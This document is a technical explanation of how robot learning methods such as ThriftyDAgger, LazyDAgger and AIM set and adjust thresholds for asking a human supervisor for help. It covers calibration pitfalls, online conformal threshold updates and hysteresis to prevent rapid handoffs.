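ThriftyDAgger computes novelty using five networks trained on different samples of the data. Each network proposes an action, and the novelty score is the average variance of the action's components across the networks. Risk is one minus the estimated probability that the robot will finish the task from its current state, with a slight discount for later success. Because the two scores have different scales, the algorithm sets a separate threshold for each, at the (1 − α) quantile of that score. The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold.

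Two gates joined by "or" ask more often than either would alone. If N is the event that novelty is too high and R the event that risk is too high, the request rate is:

P(N or R) = P(N) + P(R) − P(N and R)

The quantile rule makes P(N) and P(R) both equal to α, so the rate is 2α minus the overlap. It ranges from α, when the two scores are high at exactly the same steps, to 2α, when they are never high together. Independent scores would give 2α − α², which for α = 0.01 is 1.99%, close to the 2% maximum.

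The ring task results fit this calculation. Hoque and colleagues also trained the robot with each score alone, at the same α of 0.01. With novelty alone, it made 87 requests in 9,064 robot steps, or 0.96%. With risk alone, it made 60 in 7,445, or 0.81%. With both, it made 84 in 5,847, or 1.44%. Each version trained its own policy, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the request rate was just below the 1% budget with either score alone and exceeded it by almost half with both.

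Hoque and colleagues report ThriftyDAgger's switching rates as 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, and describe both as approximately within the 1% budget. But the budget covers both kinds of request together, and the rates add up to 1.94%, nearly twice the target, if no switch is counted as both. The paper doesn't state the denominator for these percentages. It can't be all 10,000 steps, since 1.15% would then be 115 novelty switches and there were only 84 interventions. The percentages match 67 novelty switches and 46 risk switches in 5,847 robot steps. If those are the counts, they add up to 113, so 29 of the 84 interventions met both conditions and the combined rate was 1.44%.

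The simplest correction is to give each gate half the budget, which puts the combined rate on the recorded scores between α/2 and α. Any shares that add up to α keep the total within the budget, even with three gates, so a user who knows that one score catches more mistakes can give its gate a larger share. Both scores were useful in the ring task, where the robot completed 73 of 100 attempts after training with both and 49 after training with either one alone.

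Splitting wastes part of the budget when the scores overlap. If they always rise together, two gates at α/2 produce a rate of only α/2, and the supervisor has time for twice as many requests. A user who has recorded both scores at every step can avoid this by calibrating the combined rule:

1. Rank all steps by novelty and, separately, by risk, with the highest score first.
2. Give each step the better of its two ranks.
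3. Find the largest rank c for which no more than αn steps have a rank of c or better.
4. Set each threshold at the score in position c + 1 of its own ranking.

At α = 0.01, the two gates together may flag ten of 1,000 steps. If each gate flags the top ten steps in its ranking and four steps are in both, they flag 16 steps, a rate of 1.6%. Flagging the top five from each, with one in both, gives nine steps, and flagging the top six, with two in both, gives ten. Each gate should therefore flag 0.6% of steps, slightly more than the 0.5% an equal split would allow. The overlap is estimated from only a few steps, so this calculation needs at least as much data as setting a single threshold.

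### Common errors in applying the rule

The most serious mistake is to set the thresholds from scores on demonstrations. The networks have trained on those states and tend to agree there, so novelty is low. If 1% of the demonstration scores exceed a threshold, the robot's scores may exceed it constantly once it acts alone. Hoque and colleagues' text bases the thresholds on states that the robot has visited, but the pseudocode in their appendix sets the first ones from the supervisor's demonstrations.

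Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest how large the mismatch can be. Their gate, Diff-DAgger, uses the training loss of a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise. They set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on the training demonstrations, 0.99 for most tasks. In some tasks, the robot requests help only after two high scores in a row. They applied the same quantile and the same required number of consecutive high scores to ThriftyDAgger and to a gate based on disagreement between five networks. They trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, ran it for 100 episodes without help, and recorded whether the gate would have triggered a request. The table shows the share of episodes in which it would have.

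| Task | Gate | Successful episodes | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Diff-DAgger | 23% | 88% |
| Stacking | Five networks | 69% | 81% |
| Stacking | ThriftyDAgger | 79% | 95% |
| Pushing, one expert | Diff-DAgger | 8% | 83% |
| Pushing, one expert | Five networks | 89% | 100% |
| Pushing, one expert | ThriftyDAgger | 98% | 100% |
| Pushing, two experts | Diff-DAgger | 48% | 100% |
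| Pushing, two experts | Five networks | 10% | 29% |
| Pushing, two experts | ThriftyDAgger | 34% | 58% |

In the stacking task, the robot plans eight steps at a time and the expert needs about 60 steps, so an episode of that length has about eight decisions. If each decision had a 1% chance of a high score, at most 8% of episodes would contain one. The two comparison gates would have triggered help requests in 69% and 79% of the successful episodes.

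A threshold set from demonstrations can also produce too few requests. In the third task, two experts pushed the object round in opposite directions, and the threshold was the 0.9 quantile. The networks disagreed even on familiar states because both directions were correct. Lee and colleagues think this disagreement in the training data made the comparison gates insensitive to real trouble. The five-network gate missed 71% of the failures. Such a threshold can therefore overload the supervisor in one task and leave most failures undetected in another, and the demonstrations give little indication of which will happen.

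Holding some demonstrations back from training removes part of the bias, since the networks haven't fitted them, but these demonstrations still don't include the states that only the robot reaches. If only demonstrations are available, the resulting threshold is a temporary one for a closely watched first run, and it should be recalculated from that run's scores.

Tied scores cause a different problem. A risk estimate can't exceed 1, and if the robot rarely succeeds, many states may have estimates that round to 1. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 scores are exactly 1.00. The eleventh-highest score is then 1.00, no score is strictly above it, and the robot never asks. Changing the test to "equal or above" produces 40 requests, four times the budget. Storing more decimal places solves the problem if rounding caused the ties. Otherwise, the user can choose which ten of the 40 steps qualify by using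 a second score, such as novelty. The user could also have the robot ask at random in a quarter of the tied cases, which meets the budget but ignores any difference in danger between them. The user can detect the problem before switching on the gate by counting the recorded scores above β_H.

The third mistake is to count steps when the supervisor was in control. The robot can't request a takeover during those steps, so counting them makes the request rate look lower than it is. The table shows both calculations for ThriftyDAgger's three training experiments, all with a budget of 1%.

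| Task | Requests | Share of all steps | Share of robot steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84 | 0.84% | 1.44% |
| Block stacking | 153 | 1.53% | 2.64% |
| Cable routing | 27 | 1.80% | 2.34% |

The ring task appears within budget in one column and well over it in the other. The other two tasks exceed even 2%, the most that two gates can produce on the scores used to set them, so the "or" rule alone can't explain their rates. Sampling error, changes in the policy during training and repeated requests for the same difficulty could all have contributed.

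Including scores from supervisor steps also distorts the threshold. Suppose a trial run has 1,000 robot steps and 400 supervisor steps, and the threshold is set to flag the top 1% of all scores, which is 14 steps. The supervisor is often in control because the situation is difficult, so supervisor steps may score high. If they account for all 14, the gate flags none of the robot's steps. If they all score low, the 14 come from the robot's 1,000 steps, and the request rate is 1.4% instead of 1%.

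The calculation should include every step at which the robot was in control when the gate checked the score, including the step at which it asked for help. ThriftyDAgger stores the state that triggers a request with the supervisor's data, because the supervisor chooses the action there. Leaving out all of the supervisor's data would therefore remove these states. The remaining scores from a gated run would all lie at or below the old threshold, and a new quantile would come out too low.

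## Keeping the request rate on target while the robot learns

A threshold that gives the target request rate when the user sets it can miss that rate a few episodes later. Scores above the threshold are rare, so a modest shift in the scores changes the request rate a lot. Suppose the gate scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so that 1% of them exceed a threshold of 0.461. If all scores fall by 20%, 0.32% exceed it. If they all rise by 20%, 2.15% do.

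Retraining shifts the scores directly. Once the networks have learned from the supervisor's actions in a difficult state, they tend to agree there, so the novelty score falls. Retraining also changes which states the robot visits. A robot that has learned to grasp the ring spends more time trying to thread it over the cylinder, where its scores may be quite different.

Interventions also affect which states the robot sees. When the robot runs without help, a wedged ring may produce 17 high scores in a row. With the gate on, the supervisor steps in at the first one, so the other 16 never occur. The supervisor then brings the robot to later states it might not have reached alone.

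Li and colleagues point out that a gate based on the policy's own uncertainty is tied to one version of the policy, so it needs recalibrating when the policy changes. Recalibration takes data, and in their simulations they recorded 50 new runs after each round of training to recalibrate or retrain three of the gates they compared. They left those three out of their real-robot tests, where they had only 20 runs per round and found calibration highly unstable.

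### Recomputing the quantile

ThriftyDAgger recalculates its request thresholds after every episode, using all the states the robot has visited. Hoque and colleagues define the rule so that the current networks score the old states again. This removes the part of the drift caused by retraining, which would remain if the thresholds were quantiles of stored scores. It requires saving the observations as well as the scores.

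In the pseudocode, the algorithm recalculates the thresholds just before it updates the policy and the risk estimate, so each episode runs with thresholds calculated for the previous versions of both. Updating the policy and risk estimate first avoids this.

Rescoring can't correct for a change in the states the robot visits. In the exponential example, suppose such a change alters the scores by 20%, and half of the robot's steps so far came after it. The table shows the request rate under three ways of setting the threshold for a target of 1%.

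| Threshold based on | Rate if scores fell by 20% | Rate if scores rose by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the change | 0.32% | 2.15% |
| All steps so far | 0.52% | 1.40% |
| Steps since the change | 1% | 1% |

A full history therefore reacts slowly, and more slowly as it grows. A window of only the most recent steps reacts faster but contains fewer high scores. At α = 0.01, a window needs the 10,000 steps calculated earlier to keep the error in the request rate to about 10%. The robot acted for only 5,847 steps in all of ThriftyDAgger's ring training, so even the full history would be too short for that precision, and a window of recent steps would be less precise still.

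A third option is to keep the old scores and correct them for their trend, as S-Aware Gating does. For example, if typical scores have halved since the first episodes, the user can halve the early scores before taking the quantile. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, train a second model to predict the quantile's next value. They tested this, together with a correction for accumulated misses, on forecasts of Covid deaths in California. During one winter wave, the official forecast's 80% ranges missed the true figure in eight weeks out of ten, while the corrected ranges missed it in three out of ten.

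Typical and high scores may follow different trends, which can put a gate's threshold in the wrong place. Retraining can make the robot more confident in common states without changing its scores in rare, difficult ones. Halving all the old scores to match the drop in common states would then set the threshold too low, and the robot would request help too often. If high scores fall faster than typical ones, the corrected threshold will be too high, and some errors won't trigger a request.

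### Adjusting the threshold after every step

The software can adjust the threshold slightly at every step where the robot is in control, instead of recalculating a quantile. It raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after a request and lowers it by ηα after a step without one, where the user chooses the step size η. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a request raises the threshold by 0.0495 and a step without one lowers it by 0.0005. Offsetting the increase from one request therefore takes 99 steps without a request, so the threshold rises if requests come more often than once in 100 steps and falls if they come less often.

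The rule comes from online conformal prediction, a family of methods that put a range around each prediction and adjust its width so that the true value falls inside at a chosen rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) gives the same two step sizes, one applied after a miss and the other after a hit. These methods need the true value before they can adjust the range. A gate can control its request rate without that feedback, because a request is visible as soon as it happens.

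Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the long-run rate stays close to the target for any sequence of bounded scores. The proof is short. Let r_t be 1 if the robot asks for help at scored step t and 0 if it doesn't, and let β_t be the request threshold at that step. The update is:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η(r_t − α)

Adding up the changes over T scored steps with R requests in total gives β_{T+1} − β_1 = η(R − αT). Dividing by ηT gives:

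R/T − α = (β_{T+1} − β_1) / (ηT)

The error in the request rate therefore depends only on how far the threshold has moved from its starting value. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, it can't move far. A threshold of 1 or more produces no requests, so it can only fall. A threshold below 0 produces a request at every step, so it can only rise. If it starts between 0 and 1, it stays between −ηα and 1 + η(1 − α), a range of width 1 + η. This gives the bound:

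|R/T − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηT)

For η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 1.05/500 = 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points, so a target of 1% gives a rate between 0.79% and 1.21%. The total number of requests never differs from αT by more than (1 + η)/η = 21, however long the robot runs. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so the bound still holds through retraining, new states and runs of similar scores.

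The guarantee is weak over short periods. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a bound of this form holds over every window of steps, not just those beginning at the first step. In a window of 1,000 steps (33 minutes at 2 seconds a step), the target is 10 requests, but the bound allows up to 31.

The rule could have reduced ThriftyDAgger's requests in the ring and block-stacking tasks. With η = 0.05 and scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows at most 79 requests in the ring task's 5,847 robot steps, where ThriftyDAgger made 84. It allows about the same number in block stacking, where ThriftyDAgger made 153. In cable routing, the robot acted for about 1,155 steps, and the bound allows up to 32 requests, more than the 27 ThriftyDAgger made.

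The software should keep the threshold fixed while the supervisor is in control. Otherwise, a 50-step intervention would lower it by 0.025 and undo half the rise from the request that began the intervention. If the robot has two gate scores, the user can rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and apply the update to the larger one at each step, so that the bound covers all requests together.

### Choosing the step size

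A larger η gives a tighter bound and a faster reaction, but makes the threshold jump further after each request. The last column of the table shows how many steps without a request the update needs to lower the threshold from 0.68 to 0.34, assuming that retraining has halved the correct value.

| η | Rise after a request | Largest error in 10,000 steps | Quiet steps to fall by 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
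| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 points | 3,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.21 points | 680 |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.06 points | 170 |

The update reacts much faster to rising scores than to falling ones. At η = 0.05, about seven requests in quick succession raise the threshold by 0.34, so the supervisor gets too many requests for only a short time. Lowering the threshold by the same amount takes 680 steps, or 23 minutes at 2 seconds a step. During that time the robot might not ask for help at all, even if it is still making mistakes.

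A high η causes a different kind of error when problems come close together. At η = 0.2, a second problem shortly after a request has to score almost 0.2 higher than the first to trigger another request, so the robot asks about the first problem and may carry on through the rest.

Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the highest recent score. They found that the threshold becomes volatile when η is very high and may not keep up with rapid changes when η is very low. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same tradeoff and proposes running several controllers with different settings and combining them.

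Another option is to shrink η over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that the threshold then settles on the right value if the data are stable. With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles and keeps returning to values so extreme that the prediction range includes everything or nothing. A gate with such a threshold would make the robot ask whatever its score is, or prevent it from asking at all. Shrinking steps suit a robot that has finished training, but while it is still learning, they would make the threshold slower to respond to each new version of the policy.

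The user can also combine the two approaches by resetting the threshold to a quantile of rescored recent states after each retraining and running the online update between resets. This avoids the long period without requests after scores fall, but each reset starts a new stretch with its own error of up to 21 requests. Five stretches in 10,000 steps would widen the bound from 0.21 to 1.05 percentage points, so it is best to reset only after large policy updates.

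The update controls the number of requests but doesn't ensure that they fall on the steps where the robot needs help. The same bound would hold if the gate scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot would then ask for help at random. It would also hold for a score that was high when the robot was right and low when it was wrong.

### Tracking the expert's actions instead of the request rate

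Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use a similar update for a different purpose. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around each action the robot proposes and adjusts the width so that the expert's action falls inside at a chosen rate. The update therefore tracks the robot's error, and their α is the share of expert actions that fall outside the range, not the share of steps with a request.

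The update needs the expert's action, so it skips every step where the expert doesn't act. To make up for the skipped steps, it divides the step size by the probability of getting feedback at the current step. If that probability is one in five, each observed action counts five times as much. The robot asks for help when the range is wider than a second threshold, τ, which Zhao and colleagues tuned by hand and kept fixed.

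In one test of ConformalDAgger, a simulated robot learned to move a cup to a goal, with a program as the expert. In the sixth of 15 rounds, the expert switched to a different goal. The expert's share of control immediately rose from about 20% to about 60%, while it stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The robot trained with ConformalDAgger then adapted to the new goal faster. In a test with a real arm and a human expert, the robot also requested more help when the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to a zigzag.

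Asking for more help is useful when a robot's task has changed, but a supervisor with a fixed amount of time couldn't have provided three times as much. The request rate also depends on τ. At 0.03, half the value used in the main simulation, the robot asked for help 70–80% of the time even before the expert changed goals. At 0.18 and above, it could fail to ask at all, and the update then depended on feedback that the expert volunteered.

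In these experiments, the robot got plenty of feedback it had not requested, because the expert stepped in at random with a probability of 20% per step. Without that feedback, a robot with a narrow range and a wrong action would never ask for help, so it would never get the label that could widen the range. Random checks at a 20% rate would also far exceed a request budget of 1%. Zhao and colleagues add that their coverage guarantee is asymptotic, while robots usually run for a limited time.

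Some robots can get feedback without asking anyone. Huang and colleagues had a simulated car predict how close other vehicles would be three steps later, and it could check each prediction once those steps had passed. The car switched to a cautious driving policy when its prediction plus the tracked margin exceeded a hand-set threshold. At speeds above those it had trained on, it lasted an average of 37.8 seconds of a 40-second drive, compared with 19.4 for the fast policy alone. However, its average speed was 23.9 metres per second instead of 35.1. A gate that calls a person could use the same kind of prediction, but it would detect only errors that show up in the forecast.

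Later work has focused on the missing feedback. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) keeps the long-run coverage guarantee and adds a limit on regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of a robot on its own between requests. At each step, the algorithm either makes a prediction and gets no feedback, or asks for the correct answer and makes no prediction. It asks at random, at a set rate, and uses the answers to estimate how well every possible threshold would have done.

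Their guarantee requires many requests. The recommended request rate for a run of T steps is T^(−1/3), which is 4.6% of steps when T is 10,000. The rate falls to 1% only for a run of a million steps, which takes 23 days at 2 seconds a step. The requests are spread across easy and hard steps alike, so most of them measure errors without preventing any. The proof also assumes that the algorithm's choices don't affect the data that follow, but a robot's actions determine what it sees next.

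### When a fixed rate is the wrong target

A request rate that stays exactly on target may still not suit the robot. A small budget leaves most errors uncorrected while the robot performs poorly, and can be too large once it performs well. If the robot is wrong at only 0.1% of steps, at least nine out of ten requests under a 1% budget are unnecessary. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* criticizes ThriftyDAgger's preset rate for this reason and presents its own method, AIM, as making fewer requests as the robot improves.

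AIM's gate score is a proxy Q-function, a network that takes a state and an action and estimates how likely the expert is to step in. It is trained to output −1 for the expert's action and +1 for a robot action that differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Another training term passes high values back to earlier states, so the robot can request help before it makes a mistake. Removing this term cut the trained driving policy's success rate from 82% to 57%.

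AIM sets the request threshold at the 95th percentile of these values (δ = 0.05) over the states in which the robot has acted, scored with the actions it would now take in them. It recalculates the threshold during training. In the first two runs, the expert watches and decides when to step in. After that, the gate triggers the requests.

The paper compares AIM with ThriftyDAgger in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and MiniGrid, a grid of rooms in which the robot must open doors to reach a goal. Each method could use up to 2,000 expert steps. In the table, the human share of control is the share of training steps in which the expert acted.

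| Simulation | Method | Human share of control | Success after training, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | AIM | 24% | 82% |
| MetaDrive | ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% |
| MiniGrid | AIM | 9% | 63% |
| MiniGrid | ThriftyDAgger | 27% | 42% |

Each success rate is an average over five training runs, using the best version of the policy from each. In MetaDrive, AIM came close to the expert's success rate of 84%, but with a slightly larger human share than ThriftyDAgger. Its advantage there came from requesting help at more useful moments. MiniGrid was the only environment where AIM also needed less help, about 400 expert steps compared with 2,000.

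All the experts were trained policies, which respond instantly and don't tire, and the paper includes no study with people. The two methods also had different settings. ThriftyDAgger used a 5% quantile for novelty and a 1% quantile for risk, so its combined rate on the scores used for calibration could be from 5% to 6%.

### Do AIM's requests shrink on their own?

According to the paper, requests decline without a hand-set schedule because the Q-values fall as the robot's actions approach the expert's. But the threshold is a percentile of the same Q-values. If every value fell by 0.3, the threshold would also fall by 0.3, and the robot would request help at the same steps. Apart from ties, 5% of the stored states always lie above the threshold, however good the robot becomes.

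Requests fell in the experiments. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM requested help only near these obstacles after 2,000 training steps. It made no requests at the roadblock after 3,000 steps and none anywhere after 4,000, when ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help near both obstacles.

One possible explanation is that the stored states include some from early, clumsy driving. Suppose 300 of them come from near-collisions and have higher Q-values than anything the robot now meets. With 4,000 states stored, the top 5% is 200 states, all near-collisions, so the robot's current Q-values never exceed the threshold and it makes no requests. Once more than 6,000 states are stored, the top 5% is more than 300 states, so the threshold drops into the range of the robot's current Q-values and requests start again, even though the robot is driving no worse. If the robot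 learns to handle the old near-collisions, their Q-values fall and requests return sooner.

In this example the decline in the request rate would be temporary, and AIM's runs may have been too short to show the rate rising again. They lasted about 7,700 steps in MetaDrive and 4,400 in MiniGrid, including the expert's steps. A threshold recalculated over a recent window would prevent even the temporary decline by holding the rate near 5%.

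A fixed minimum Q-value would let the request rate fall permanently as the robot improves. Since the training targets are −1 and +1, the user could have the robot ask for help only when the Q-value is above both the percentile threshold and zero. The percentile would limit requests while the robot performs poorly, and the minimum would prevent unnecessary ones once it performs well. However, the robot would miss any error with a negative Q-value, even when the supervisor has time to help.

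Reward-DAgger has no target request rate. A separate, pretrained model estimates task progress from the camera images, and the robot requests help if the estimate drops sharply over the last 75 readings or shows no upward trend over the last 225. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the policy's internal workings, Li and colleagues kept the same settings through every round of training and on all eight of their tasks.

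The method was tested on four real tasks with human supervisors. The table shows how many of 20 attempts the robot completed without help, before the interventions and after two rounds of training.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Remove two objects from a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% |

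With 20 attempts, a difference of 5 percentage points is a single attempt, so only the larger gaps are informative. Li and colleagues also report a score that divides the joint success rate of robot and supervisor by one plus the share of episodes with an intervention. Since success can't exceed 100%, the basket task scores imply that the supervisor intervened in at most 70% of Reward-DAgger's episodes at first, 40% after one round and 30% after two. This fits a gate that requests help less often as the robot improves, but nothing would have kept the requests within a supervisor's budget in the early rounds.

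The gate also reacts only after something has gone wrong. A robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the lack of progress triggers a request. Li and colleagues consider this a limitation when failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### Budgets that change over time

A user who keeps a budget can still change it on a schedule. Hoque and colleagues suggest setting α higher during training than in later use, when the policy is usually better, and lower at night, when fewer operators are available.

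Research on learning from data streams offers a way to plan the training budget. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) describes a method that raises the label budget after detecting a change in the data, then lowers it below normal until the total is back on plan. With a normal budget of 1%, for example, a robot could request help at 3% of steps for 1,000 steps after a change and at 0.5% for the next 4,000. The total would be 30 + 20 = 50 requests, the same as 1% of 5,000 steps. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes a similar approach and explains that when the task changes, a model needs more labels to replace what it has learned.

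The survey also warns that software can hardly detect a real change in the task without labels. Retraining is easier to plan for because the user knows when it happens. A change in the surroundings, such as a new type of cable, may go unnoticed until the robot has made mistakes, and the budget would rise too late to catch them.

The online update works with a changing budget if the software uses the current α at each step. The same proof then shows that the overall request rate stays within (1 + η)/(ηT) of the average budget. But the threshold can rise only after requests, so if the budget dropped suddenly in the evening, the robot would first make several requests over the new budget. Separate thresholds for day and night avoid this, and the request rate under each threshold then has its own bound over the steps when that threshold is used.

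If each intervention lasts 50 steps, as in the earlier example, a supervisor who has 15 minutes an hour during the day can support an α of 0.0056, and one who has three minutes an hour at night can support 0.0009. If the robot makes a mistake every 100 steps, requests can cover at most 56% of its mistakes during the day and 9% at night. A lower night budget is therefore safe only if the robot does easier work at night, or work in which an uncorrected mistake does little harm.

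## Using two thresholds to stop rapid handoffs

A robot can meet its target request rate over a whole day and still make a dozen requests in one minute. This happens when the gate score hovers near the request threshold, so small changes in the score repeatedly switch control between the robot and the supervisor. Engineers call this chattering. A thermostat avoids it by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A gate can also use two thresholds, so that the robot requests help when the score is above β_H and takes control back only when the score falls below a lower hand-back threshold, β_R. The gap between these thresholds is the hysteresis band, where control does not switch.

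The table applies both kinds of gate to the same eight scores, with each switch taking effect at once.

| Step | Gate score | One threshold, 0.5 | Band, 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | robot | robot |
| 2 | 0.55 | supervisor | supervisor |
| 3 | 0.48 | robot | supervisor |
| 4 | 0.52 | supervisor | supervisor |
| 5 | 0.47 | robot | supervisor |
| 6 | 0.53 | supervisor | supervisor |
| 7 | 0.35 | robot | supervisor |
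| 8 | 0.15 | robot | robot |

One threshold produces six switches and three supervisor steps, while two thresholds produce two switches and six supervisor steps. The supervisor burden is therefore 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 6 with two, where L is the time a switch takes relative to an action. Two thresholds give the lower burden whenever L is greater than 0.75. At L = 5, the burdens are 33 with one threshold and 16 with two.

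The band also affects which errors go uncorrected. With one threshold, the robot acts alone at steps 3 and 5, although its scores there are almost as high as at the steps where it asks for help. With the band, the supervisor acts at both steps. Raising the single threshold to 0.6 would also stop the chattering, but the robot would get no help at any step.

A hand-back threshold of 0.2 is lower than necessary for this trace. At 0.45 there are still only two switches, and the supervisor acts for five steps instead of six. At 0.48 the chattering partly returns, with four switches. At 0.1 the supervisor is still in control when the trace ends.

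### LazyDAgger's algorithm

LazyDAgger adds such a band to SafeDAgger, but it uses a different measurement on each side. Hoque and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. The supervisor records demonstrations. The algorithm trains the robot's policy on one part of them (70% in the tests on simulated walking and running) and keeps the rest for the classifier.
2. It trains the classifier f on both parts to predict whether the action discrepancy in a state is at least β_H.
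3. Each round starts in autonomous mode. At every step the policy proposes an action, whoever is in control.
4. In autonomous mode, the robot carries out its action if f(s) is below 0.5. Otherwise the supervisor acts at that same step.
5. When the supervisor acts, the algorithm stores the state with the supervisor's action. It then adds random noise to the action, and the robot carries out the noisy version.
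6. It measures the distance between the robot's proposal and the supervisor's original action. If this is below β_R, the next step begins in autonomous mode. Otherwise the supervisor stays in control, whatever the classifier predicts.
7. At the end of the round, it retrains the policy and the classifier on the enlarged data.

The noise pushes the robot into states near the difficult one, so the supervisor also demonstrates what to do in those. In the simulated running task, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.55, on actions that range from −1 to 1. This isn't a problem when the supervisor is a program, but a person would notice that the robot wasn't quite doing what they commanded. Hoque and colleagues left the noise out when a person supervised their cloth-folding robot.

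### Why the hand-back test measures instead of predicting

In autonomous mode, the algorithm has to predict the discrepancy because the supervisor isn't acting. When the supervisor is in control, their action is already available at every step, so the algorithm can compute the exact discrepancy by comparing it with the robot's proposed action. SafeDAgger still relies on the classifier instead, which can end an intervention by wrongly predicting that the robot is ready.

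Even a fairly good classifier ends many interventions early. Suppose a difficulty lasts ten steps, and the classifier has a 20% chance of wrongly marking each step as safe, independently of the others. The chance that the supervisor keeps control throughout is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The classifier is also likely to be least accurate during interventions, because the robot requests them in states for which it has little data.

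A measured discrepancy covers only one action in one state, so it can be low even if the robot is about to make a mistake. For example, the robot and the supervisor may agree by coincidence because both would keep moving straight ahead, and the robot may then go wrong at the next turn. The discrepancy can also be high when the robot's action would work. If a person picks up a cloth by its left corner and the robot proposes the right corner, the two actions are far apart even if both would work.

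Because the two decisions use different measurements, the two thresholds also don't always prevent chattering. Suppose the measured discrepancy falls below β_R, control returns to the robot, and the classifier gives the next state an f(s) of 0.7. The supervisor must then act again before the robot moves. If the classifier is wrong about that whole region, this can repeat at every step, and lowering β_R won't help if the robot and the supervisor already agree closely. Retraining may correct the classifier, but in the simulated walking and running tests it happened only every 5,000 steps.

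A log that records only who acted would show one long intervention here, although the supervisor may have released and retaken the controls several times. At L = 5, each needless release and recall takes as long as ten actions. The software can avoid this by running the classifier on the next state before it releases the supervisor. But a classifier that keeps raising false alarms would then keep the supervisor at the controls, so the user should log these cases and retrain sooner. The software can also block new requests for a short time after a hand-back. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot that calls another AI model for help normally waits six decisions between calls.

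### LazyDAgger in simulation

Hoque and colleagues first tested LazyDAgger on HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, three running and walking tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Trained policies acted as supervisors, and each result is an average over three random seeds. LazyDAgger made 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant. The robots it trained matched or beat those from every other method tested.

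Besides the band, the two gates differed in their request thresholds. Hoque and colleagues left SafeDAgger's β_H at the value given by the 20% rule, but for LazyDAgger they raised it to reduce requests and set β_R as a fraction of it. The higher request threshold alone should remove some switches. In the later ring-threading experiment, for example, LazyDAgger had 82 interventions and SafeDAgger had 334, partly because LazyDAgger's request threshold was 0.015 and SafeDAgger's was 0.008.

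Hoque and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing two versions of the algorithm, each with one part removed. One version also used the classifier to decide when to hand back control, and the other added no noise to the supervisor's actions. The full algorithm produced better policies than either version on the three tasks, except that handing back by classifier worked about as well on Walker2D. The full algorithm also used more supervisor actions than either version, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage.

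Neither ablation isolates the effect of using two thresholds. Replacing the measured discrepancy with the classifier also removes the lower threshold, because the classifier uses only β_H. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with a gate that measures the discrepancy but uses the same threshold in both directions. The closest substitute is Hoque and colleagues' test of nine threshold settings per task, in which lowering β_R modestly raised both the reward and the burden on the supervisor.

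### LazyDAgger on a cloth-folding robot

In the cloth-folding trials with a human supervisor, the robot used the same two gates but did no further learning. Each trial allowed 15 actions, whether by the robot or the supervisor. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger's gate, two of ten with SafeDAgger's and none without help. If the two gates were equally good, a gap this large between them would occur by chance about 2% of the time, according to an exact test.

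LazyDAgger switched control 21 times, 60% fewer than SafeDAgger's 53. Part of the reduction came from shorter trials, because successful trials ended early. Robot and supervisor together took 90 actions with LazyDAgger and 142 with SafeDAgger. Per action, LazyDAgger switched 37% less often. The supervisor took nearly half of all actions with LazyDAgger and about a quarter with SafeDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues' appendix lists β_R and β_H as equal, at 0.004 in this experiment and 0.001 in their simulated cloth-smoothing test, so a gap between the thresholds can't explain these gains. LazyDAgger still switched less than SafeDAgger in both cases. The most likely reason is that it used the measured discrepancy, which kept the supervisor in control until the robot's actions actually agreed with the supervisor's. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot kept making progress after short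 interventions but ran out of actions, which fits this explanation.

The other three SafeDAgger failures and both LazyDAgger failures happened because the robot did not request help even though its action was far from the supervisor's. A better hand-back rule can't prevent these undetected errors because no intervention began. The two gates used the same test for requesting help and failed this way about equally often.

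### ThriftyDAgger's stricter hand-back rule

ThriftyDAgger also measures the discrepancy once the supervisor is in control, but it adds a second condition. Control returns to the robot only if both of these are true:

- The squared distance between the two actions is below its average over the states in which the supervisor has acted.
- The risk of failure is below its median over the states the robot has visited.

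Hoque and colleagues use the first condition to check that the robot is in a familiar state, where the risk estimate can be trusted, and the second to check that it is likely to finish the task. With α = 0.01, the robot asks for help when risk is above the 99th percentile and takes back control only when it is below the 50th, so the band between these thresholds covers almost half of the states the robot normally visits.

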